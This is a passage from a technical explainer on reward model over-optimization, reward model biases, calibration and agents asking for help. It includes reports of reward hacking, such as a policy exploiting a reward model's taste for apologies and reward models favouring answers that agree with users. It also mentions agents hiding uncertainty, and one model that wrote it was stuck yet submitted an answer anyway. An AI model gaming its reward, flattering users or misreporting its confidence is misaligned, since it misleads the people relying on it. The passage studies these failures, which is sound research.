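Here π_ref is the starting model, usually the result of SFT, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. For example, a policy that always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in 1,000 has a divergence of log 1,000 = 6.9. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis:

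π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Every β points of score multiply an answer's probability by e (about 2.7), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

RLHF combines two supervised learning problems. The reward model has to predict people's choices between answers like those in its training data, and also between the trained policy's answers, which come from a different distribution. This covariate shift is unusually harmful because optimization moves the policy towards answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it.

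### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the highest score to the worst one, so its error rate across answers is 0.1 percent. It misranks only the 999 pairs that include the worst answer, out of 499,500, so its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8 percent. A test on 500 random pairs would have a 37 percent chance of containing no misranked pair.

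A fully optimized policy still gives the bad answer every time, but the damage is smaller with less optimization. For example, best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns the bad answer whenever the sample includes it, which happens 1.6 percent of the time for n = 16, 9.5 percent for n = 100 and 63 percent for n = 1,000.

The penalty also limits the damage. Suppose the bad answer has a starting probability of 0.1 percent and scores 1, while the others score about 0. Its probability under the formula for the best policy rises to 0.7 percent if β is 0.5, to 13 percent if β is 0.2 and to 96 percent if β is 0.1. But the penalty would hold back an excellent answer with the same score and starting probability just as much, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a score is deserved.

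A bad answer's rarity in the starting model gives less protection than one might expect, because the reward lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. An answer that the starting model gives one time in a thousand needs a lead of about β log 1,000, or 6.9β, to make up half of the policy's answers. An answer given one time in a billion is a million times rarer but needs only three times the lead, or 20.7β.

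### When a low error guarantees a good policy

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their work posted on the forum LessWrong, generalize this kind of example into theorems. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0, for the best possible policy, to 1, for the worst. The reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward over the training distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. They call D safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an error of at most ε has regret below L.

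Their first result is encouraging. If D gives some probability to every action in every situation, it is safe for a small enough ε. For a single choice like the one above, their sufficient condition simplifies to

ε < L × (probability of the rarest answer) / √2

With 1,000 equally frequent answers, an average error below 0.00035 is enough to keep regret below one half. With a million answers, the limit is a thousand times smaller, and a language model has far more than a million possible answers. Fluri and colleagues prove that this limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible one, so it can't be relaxed much.

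The other results start from a fixed ε. If some policy has a regret of at least L and D gives everything it does a combined probability of less than ε, D is unsafe, because a reward model could be wrong about that policy with almost no increase in its average error. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot's harmful answers written with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers rarely occur in training data, so a reward model could rate them highly and still have a very low error. Collecting better data may not help, because there can be too many such styles to cover. For instance, if ε is 1 percent and there are more than 100 separate harmful styles, at least one of them must make up less than 1 percent of any dataset.

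Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model fixes part of this. If D covers everything and the reward model's error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed to be better than the starting model, unless the starting model was already the best policy under the true reward and the penalty. But for any fixed error limit and penalty strength, the guarantee fails if bad answers are rare enough. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this failure for RLHF with Bradley–Terry comparisons and the KL penalty. Their result assumes that every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model gives very low probability, which is very likely true of language models.

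These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The paper acknowledges that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and that nobody knows how many real failures of RLHF have this cause. The theorems show that a low error alone doesn't guarantee a good policy, but experiments are needed to find out how often a low error goes with a bad policy.

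### Experiments on over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiments. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a policy against each small model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. During optimization, they recorded the small model's score, which the policy was maximizing, and the gold model's score, which represented true quality.

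The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

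Larger reward models gave a higher peak in the gold score and a slower decline after it. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once gave none, much as extra training on the same levels did not help in CoinRun. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from diverging as far, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

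Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the gold score's fall, rather than levelling off, to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and a reward model that learned "longer is better" would go on rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Independent noise in the small model's score would not explain the fall if noise and true quality were both normally distributed. Picking high-scoring answers would then partly pick answers whose noise happened to be high, but average quality would never go down. If quality and noise had equal variances, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average.

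The models in these experiments are small and old by today's standards. The experiments also leave out any gap between what people choose and what they really want, since the gold model is right by definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, so the problem doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

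Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

According to this formula, increasing K is useful only up to about log M, and beyond that the policy risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score and plain log M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to tell which is right. The square root fit better for the larger reward models. Either way, the returns diminish steeply. Going from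 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning itself.

### Accuracy on new prompts and altered answers

Researchers can also test reward models without any optimization, by changing the prompts or the answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues collected mostly new prompts from real users and tested whether each reward model scored the one right answer above three wrong ones. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which most developers had been using. Part of the drop comes from the format, because guessing gives 25 percent with four answers and 50 percent with the original's two.

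A cleaner test keeps the same questions and answers and changes only their presentation. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting quotation marks around the text. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping these formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so some of its apparent skill at mathematics came from recognizing the format.

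They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
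| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The extra training roughly halved the drop in accuracy for both kinds of chat, and it helped with alterations other than paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions, and on safety the standard model was still more accurate after the alterations. Some of the 28 alterations were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program, so the averages overstate the effect of ordinary variation in wording.

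A change of subject can lower a reward model's accuracy more than a change of wording. In one set of results from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), accuracy was 98 percent in distribution, 92 percent after changes in wording and 56 percent in a new domain, where guessing would score 50 percent. Reward models are also less reliable when the prompt calls for a particular style. *RMGAP* (2026) provides answers to each prompt in several styles, only one of which suits the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 with 84.1 percent, preferred the suitable answer in 68.0 percent of comparisons, even though each comparison involved only two answers.

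Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search a large pool of prompts for pairs of answers on which two reward models disagree most, instead of altering a fixed test set. If the models rank a pair in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, so people spend their time on pairs that are certain to reveal a mistake.

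### Preferences for length and style

Like other supervised models, reward models pick up misleading cues from the comparisons they are trained on. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies style cues such as length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. Developers have known for years that reward models tend to score longer responses higher, and some now correct for this, with mixed success.

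*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the short and long correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. An older model did much better when the correct answer was long. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove this preference for length but overcorrected, so those models did worse when the correct answer was long and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

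The same reward models penalised hedging. Their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the models scored the wrong answer higher between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Subtracting one direction from the model's internal signals reduced the biases about length and hedging, but it couldn't remove the bias towards agreement without also lowering the scores of answers that agreed with users who were right.

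Correcting a reward model for one bias can bring out another when a policy is trained on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork reward model with a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Runs without the penalty showed neither the rise in confidence nor the loss of accuracy, so the penalty caused both. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn reward moved from length to confidence. That fits the reward models' bias against hedging, though shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

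They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can certify that a correction has worked. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model and have identical test results, even when the tester knows the true reward. After optimization, one policy improves without a new bias, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third exchanges one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse.

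### Why held-out accuracy is an imperfect guide

The most important measure of a reward model is how true quality changes as a policy is optimized against it. Researchers measure this by plotting a trusted score, from people or a gold model, against the policy's divergence from the starting model, which is demanding because they must train a policy first. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is easier to measure, so researchers have checked how well it predicts true quality under optimization.

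A reward model's benchmark accuracy can predict how well it works for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per question and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and performance on other tasks. Accuracy was a less reliable guide for PPO. In experiments with 17 reward models, those that scored from about 50 to 68 percent produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers produced poor ones. The poor results came mainly from reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts.

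In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different policies. For judgements that depend on the individual user, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports lower rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, and these were the highest of the three benchmarks it compared.

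One reason is that accuracy weights all pairs equally, while optimization depends on the answers with the highest scores. In the example with 1,000 answers, the only mistake was at the top. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this in their PPO runs, where accuracy predicted best when the test pairs included answers of high true quality.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 ranks them perfectly, but it gives the policy almost no signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training must be slow if the scores of the policy's likely answers have low variance, however accurate the ranking. In the paper's bound, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum training time 10 times longer. A less accurate reward model can therefore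 produce a better policy within a given time.

Razin and colleagues also point out that what matters is the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers. Yet when Wen and colleagues replaced their test answers with ones from the policy's starting model, the predictions didn't consistently improve. The answers that cause trouble are probably ones the policy finds only during training, so a test would have to include answers the policy gives as it trains.

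*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with known answers, using a language model's estimated probability of correctness as the reward. Across 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, even though the answers were changing. So optimization doesn't always find errors in the reward to exploit. However, training lasted only 100 steps, and longer training might have found some.

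### What optimization adds

Weaknesses in a reward model that show up on a fixed set of answers are ordinary supervised learning failures. A model that prefers long answers or answers with boxes is relying on a misleading cue, and a tester can find this the same way as in an image classifier. Random noise in the scores is also an ordinary supervised failure, since it doesn't by itself make the policy worse.

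Optimization changes how often each of a reward model's mistakes matters, as it did with the faulty checkers in RLVR. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologizing until training collapsed. The preference was an error from supervised learning, and it was harmless until a policy began to search for high scores. Best-of-n sampling also over-optimizes, without changing the language model's weights, so the problem can arise without reinforcement learning wherever a learned score is combined with a strong enough search for answers that score highly.

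More comparisons of the original kind make the reward model better on average, with the diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues measured. But to correct the errors that a policy has learned to exploit, people need to compare that policy's current answers, and the reward model has to be trained on those comparisons before the policy is trained further. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by b d log k. They assumed, without testing this, that a and b stay the same from round to round.

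## Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model scores every answer, even one in a style that its training data never contained, and the score doesn't show that it is a guess. Classifiers and policies have the same weakness. It matters most for agents, because an agent that could recognize an unfamiliar situation could stop or ask someone before doing something it can't undo.

### Calibration

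A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. To check this, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin:

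ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose the delivery robot has a classifier that judges whether a door is open, and its makers check 100 of its answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points.

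A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. A classifier that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 73 percent, its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the opposite example, a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. If half its answers are right, its ECE is 45 points, yet a threshold of 0.85 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The ECE also applies only to the distribution of inputs in the test, so an ECE measured in offices with wooden doors can't be relied on in an office with glass doors.

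### Why confidence can rise away from the data

A classifier with two classes usually computes a score z and turns it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose the robot tells tile from carpet by how much light the floor reflects. Let x = 0 be the boundary between the two, and let all the training floors lie between −1 and 1. If training ends with z = 3x, the shiniest tile in the data gets a probability of 95 percent. A wet steel plate at x = 5 is neither tile nor carpet, but the classifier calls it tile with a probability of 99.99997 percent. Its confidence depends on how far the input is from the boundary, not on how far it is from the training data. Many neural networks are made of linear pieces, so they can behave the same way far from their training data. The probabilities of the known classes also have to add up to 1, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither".

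Reward models have the same fault, because the Bradley–Terry formula is the formula above with z as the difference between two answers' scores.

### What a policy's action probabilities measure

A policy network also outputs probabilities, and it is tempting to read them as confidence. But they have a different meaning, because training optimizes a different quantity. If a door is open with probability q and a classifier outputs p, its usual loss is on average

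−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. The classifier therefore has an incentive to output the true probability. A policy that takes the lift with probability p and the ramp otherwise has the expected return

p × (return by lift) + (1 − p) × (return by ramp)

If a policy takes the lift with probability p and the ramp otherwise, its expected return is a straight line in p, so the best value of p is 0 or 1 unless the two routes have equal returns. If the lift succeeds on 90 percent of trips and the ramp on 89, the best policy takes the lift every time. Training pushes the policy towards that choice whether the estimates come from a million trips or three. If the two routes are equally good, the policy may split its trips evenly even though it has plenty of data on both.

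Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The bonus prevents the policy from becoming completely certain, but engineers set its strength, and it doesn't increase when a robot enters an unfamiliar building. Overconfidence therefore takes a different form in policies than in classifiers. A policy network is still unreliable far from its training data, but an expected calibration error (ECE) calculated from its action probabilities would treat them as estimates of the chance that an action is correct, which they were never trained to be.

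### Chance and lack of data

A robot may assign a probability of 50 percent for two reasons. It may be unable to predict which of two lifts will come first because the order is random, and neither another year of logs nor a mentor who knows the building can help. Or it may be unable to predict whether the ramp is passable because it has hardly any records of the ramp, in which case the mentor can tell it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

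One network's output doesn't separate them, but several networks trained from different random seeds can. If their probabilities are pᵢ, with average p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right estimates uncertainty from chance, and the second estimates uncertainty from lack of data. Five networks that all output 0.5 give 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. Five that output 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.25 = 0.122 + 0.128, so about half the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The method fails if the networks share a mistake. Five CoinRun agents trained on levels with the coin at the far right would probably all run right even if the coin were elsewhere.

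### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs mostly use one of three signals. The simplest is low output confidence, such as a low probability for the top answer. Another is disagreement among several networks. The third is distance from familiar inputs, measured in a network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes before its output. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, then uses the distance from that point to measure how unfamiliar an input is.

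The usual score for a detector of unfamiliar inputs is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the familiar ones, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

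An agent's inputs arrive as a sequence, which makes a false alarm more likely over an episode. If frames were independent, a false alarm rate of 1 percent per frame would produce at least one false alarm in 87 percent of 200-step episodes. The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. An alarm must also come early enough to prevent harm, such as before a robot rolls down the stairs. But a sequence also provides evidence that single frames don't. If the robot has been circling for ten minutes, something is probably wrong, even if each image looks ordinary. Researchers therefore often plot the return against how often the agent asks for help.

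### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues tested such detectors on a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. A second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved, acted as the mentor and chose the next action whenever the first agent handed over control. They used the training levels to set the thresholds so that the first agent would hand over control on a chosen share of steps, such as the 20 percent where its confidence was lowest. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

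Five measures based on the action probabilities did about equally well, and all beat never asking the mentor for help. With these measures, though, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Deep SVDD did better when applied to the agent's internal features, and led the agent to ask throughout the level, but the requests had no visible connection to the coin. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five probability measures and roughly matched Deep SVDD. So the gain over never asking was evidence that the mentor was helpful, but little evidence that the detectors worked.

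Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two more policies to decide only when the mentor should act. They trained both on the test levels themselves, which a real deployment wouldn't allow, and both far outperformed every detector. The policy that received the game image handed control to the mentor on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy received only the first agent's internal features, and a detector built on an agent's features can't respond to anything they leave out. It handed over control on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, and tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

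Plaut reports later results from a version in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level. The two simplest methods did best: one asked for help when the top action's probability was low, and the other decided at random at each step whether to ask. An ensemble of networks and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Asking at random steps works partly because an agent that is still running after a long time has probably missed the coin. Plaut warns that this helps only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, asking late would not help.

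### A guarantee against irreparable errors

Ordinary trial and error can't teach an agent to avoid a mistake that it can make only once. Plaut illustrates this with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. No algorithm can do well here without outside information.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent get that information from a mentor. At each step t the agent receives an input xₜ and takes an action yₜ, and μ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that this causes no catastrophe, meaning no irreparable error. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all T steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If the agent asks, it learns what the mentor would do with that input. Its regret compares it with a mentor, πᵐ, who handles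 every step:

R = E[log Π μ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − log Π μ(xₜ, yₜ)]

One paper proves that an algorithm can make both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The algorithm asks when an input is unlike those it has asked about before, and otherwise follows a standard learning method. Many results in learning theory guarantee only that the average regret per step goes to zero, and an agent can meet that weaker guarantee even if it crashes once.

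The proof requires two assumptions besides the mentor. The first is local generalization, meaning that if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is probably safe for similar inputs. The second is that the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough to learn. A family is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on the family's flexibility, is also enough if the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

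Later work by Plaut and co-workers extends the guarantee to cover high reward in environments where actions have lasting effects and no one can reset the agent. Another result requires no mentor. The agent may decline to act, for a reward of zero, and it tries its policy only on inputs close enough to familiar ones. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually with the distance between inputs and that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

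All these results assume that the agent can measure similarity correctly, and CoinRun shows that this is a strong assumption. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so by most obvious measures the new level is very similar to a training level, even though the right action is different. Plaut replies that a suitable measure would count the two levels as dissimilar, but leaves open whether existing detectors approximate such a measure.

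### The argument for caution

Plaut argues for building agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help, or do something safe until help arrives. Developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behaviour after deployment probably comes from a difference between the two settings. Plaut rejects three other responses to this problem. Training on every possible situation is impossible because the world keeps changing. Training a system that always generalizes correctly is also impossible, because the data can leave the right action undetermined. For example, if a coffee-making robot trained on clear worktops meets a vase, its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant supervision would take too many people, and people may react too slowly.

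The vase example is less convincing for a language model, because its pretraining data already includes a lot about vases. It still applies to facts that only one customer knows. The argument also shows at most that detection is necessary, and the CoinRun results suggest it is the weakest step.

One objection is that agents will outnumber supervisors. Plaut replies that no one should deploy an agent in a high-stakes role without at least partial supervision, though commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty, and presents the method as part of training, not as a way to catch a deceptive system later. The opening observation also has exceptions, such as faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and harm from interactions between agents that are each safe alone.

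Language models can follow a crude version of this advice. In a study that Plaut describes, 12 models used tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks. Telling them exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The study included no comparison prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the gain.

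### Rewarding only correct answers

Plaut and co-workers tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model gave its chosen letter as its confidence. Together with earlier studies, their results explain why researchers have reported both good calibration and overconfidence in language models. Models trained only to predict text are well calibrated, and increasingly so as they become more capable, but models further trained for chat are not well calibrated at any level of capability. In both groups, answers with a higher probability were still more likely to be right, so the chat training had distorted the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

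We would expect that pattern from the two training objectives. Text prediction uses the classifier's loss, which is lowest on average when the model gives the true probabilities, while the average reward for correct answers is highest when the model puts all the probability on the most likely answer. But chat training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

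Rewarding only correct answers also discourages a model from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of success has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With a penalty of k for wrong answers, guessing is better than abstaining only if the chance of success is above k/(1 + k), which is one half for k = 1. Learned rewards can have a similar effect, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that began with an expression of doubt.

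Developers can instead have the model state a confidence q with its answer, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the gap between q and the outcome. One such reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. With p = 0.6, stating 60 percent gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.2. This rewards calibration only on the training questions and doesn't guarantee it on unfamiliar ones.

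### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. It had 6,000 difficult factual questions, which models answer without any tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two main measures are

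hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model got wrong out of all those it didn't get fully right. At the launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 percent of questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 on the index and ranked fourth of 36.

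The rates still vary widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed the questions that had become too easy, the lowest rate is 4 percent, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

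A model can have a high rate without making many false statements. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent, so it gets about 12 percent of all questions wrong. Its rate is about 57 percent because those wrong answers are divided by only the 21 percent of questions it doesn't get right. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, even if the model had good reason to be confident.

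Abstaining can prevent false answers, but it can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions in 38.8 percent of cases. Llama gave false descriptions in only 30 percent of cases, compared with 58.7 percent for Gemma, because it declined more often. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9 percent of the questions, which makes it safer but much less useful.

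### Asking for missing information

An agent can also lack a fact that no amount of general knowledge would supply, such as what a customer means by a "quick" pit stop. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) creates three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database (SQL) tasks by removing necessary information, making it vague or contradicting it. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts working. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing fact only if the question targets one of the gaps.

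Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. The benchmark combines them in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80 percent of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8 percent of them relevant, has an Ask-F1 of just 14.5 percent. The table gives each model's Ask-F1 and the share of tasks it completed at least once in three runs.

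| Model | SQL, all facts given | SQL, must ask | SQL, Ask-F1 | Code, all facts given | Code, must ask | Code, Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

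The drops are steep partly because a model fails a task if it leaves even one gap unresolved. Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the SQL gaps. If it resolved each of four gaps independently at that rate, it would resolve all four in 14 percent of runs. With three runs per task, it would resolve all four at least once on 36 percent of tasks, which is close to its actual result.

The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and built on false assumptions, while Gemini often asked questions that were too broad. In 45 percent of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better detection alone would not have been enough to prevent these failures.

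Reinforcement learning can also make models better at asking about gaps in a task. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, −0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Even without the final reward, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of identifying a gap is above one in four. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on SQL tasks and 17 on coding tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped on the other. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. However, every task had gaps, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would refrain from asking when a task had none.

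Newer models do much better. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, while GPT-5.4 scores 9.7. The scores are unlabeled but are probably the percentage of tasks completed. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3, compared with a combined 24 percent in April, so the test conditions may have changed as well as the models.

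## When the learner's own actions determine its data

An agent that guesses instead of asking has to continue from the result of its guess. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, everything it does afterwards builds on that edit. The case for thinking that safety problems carry over unchanged from supervised learning is weakest here, because the agent's actions help determine its data, both in training and in use.

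### How small errors accumulate

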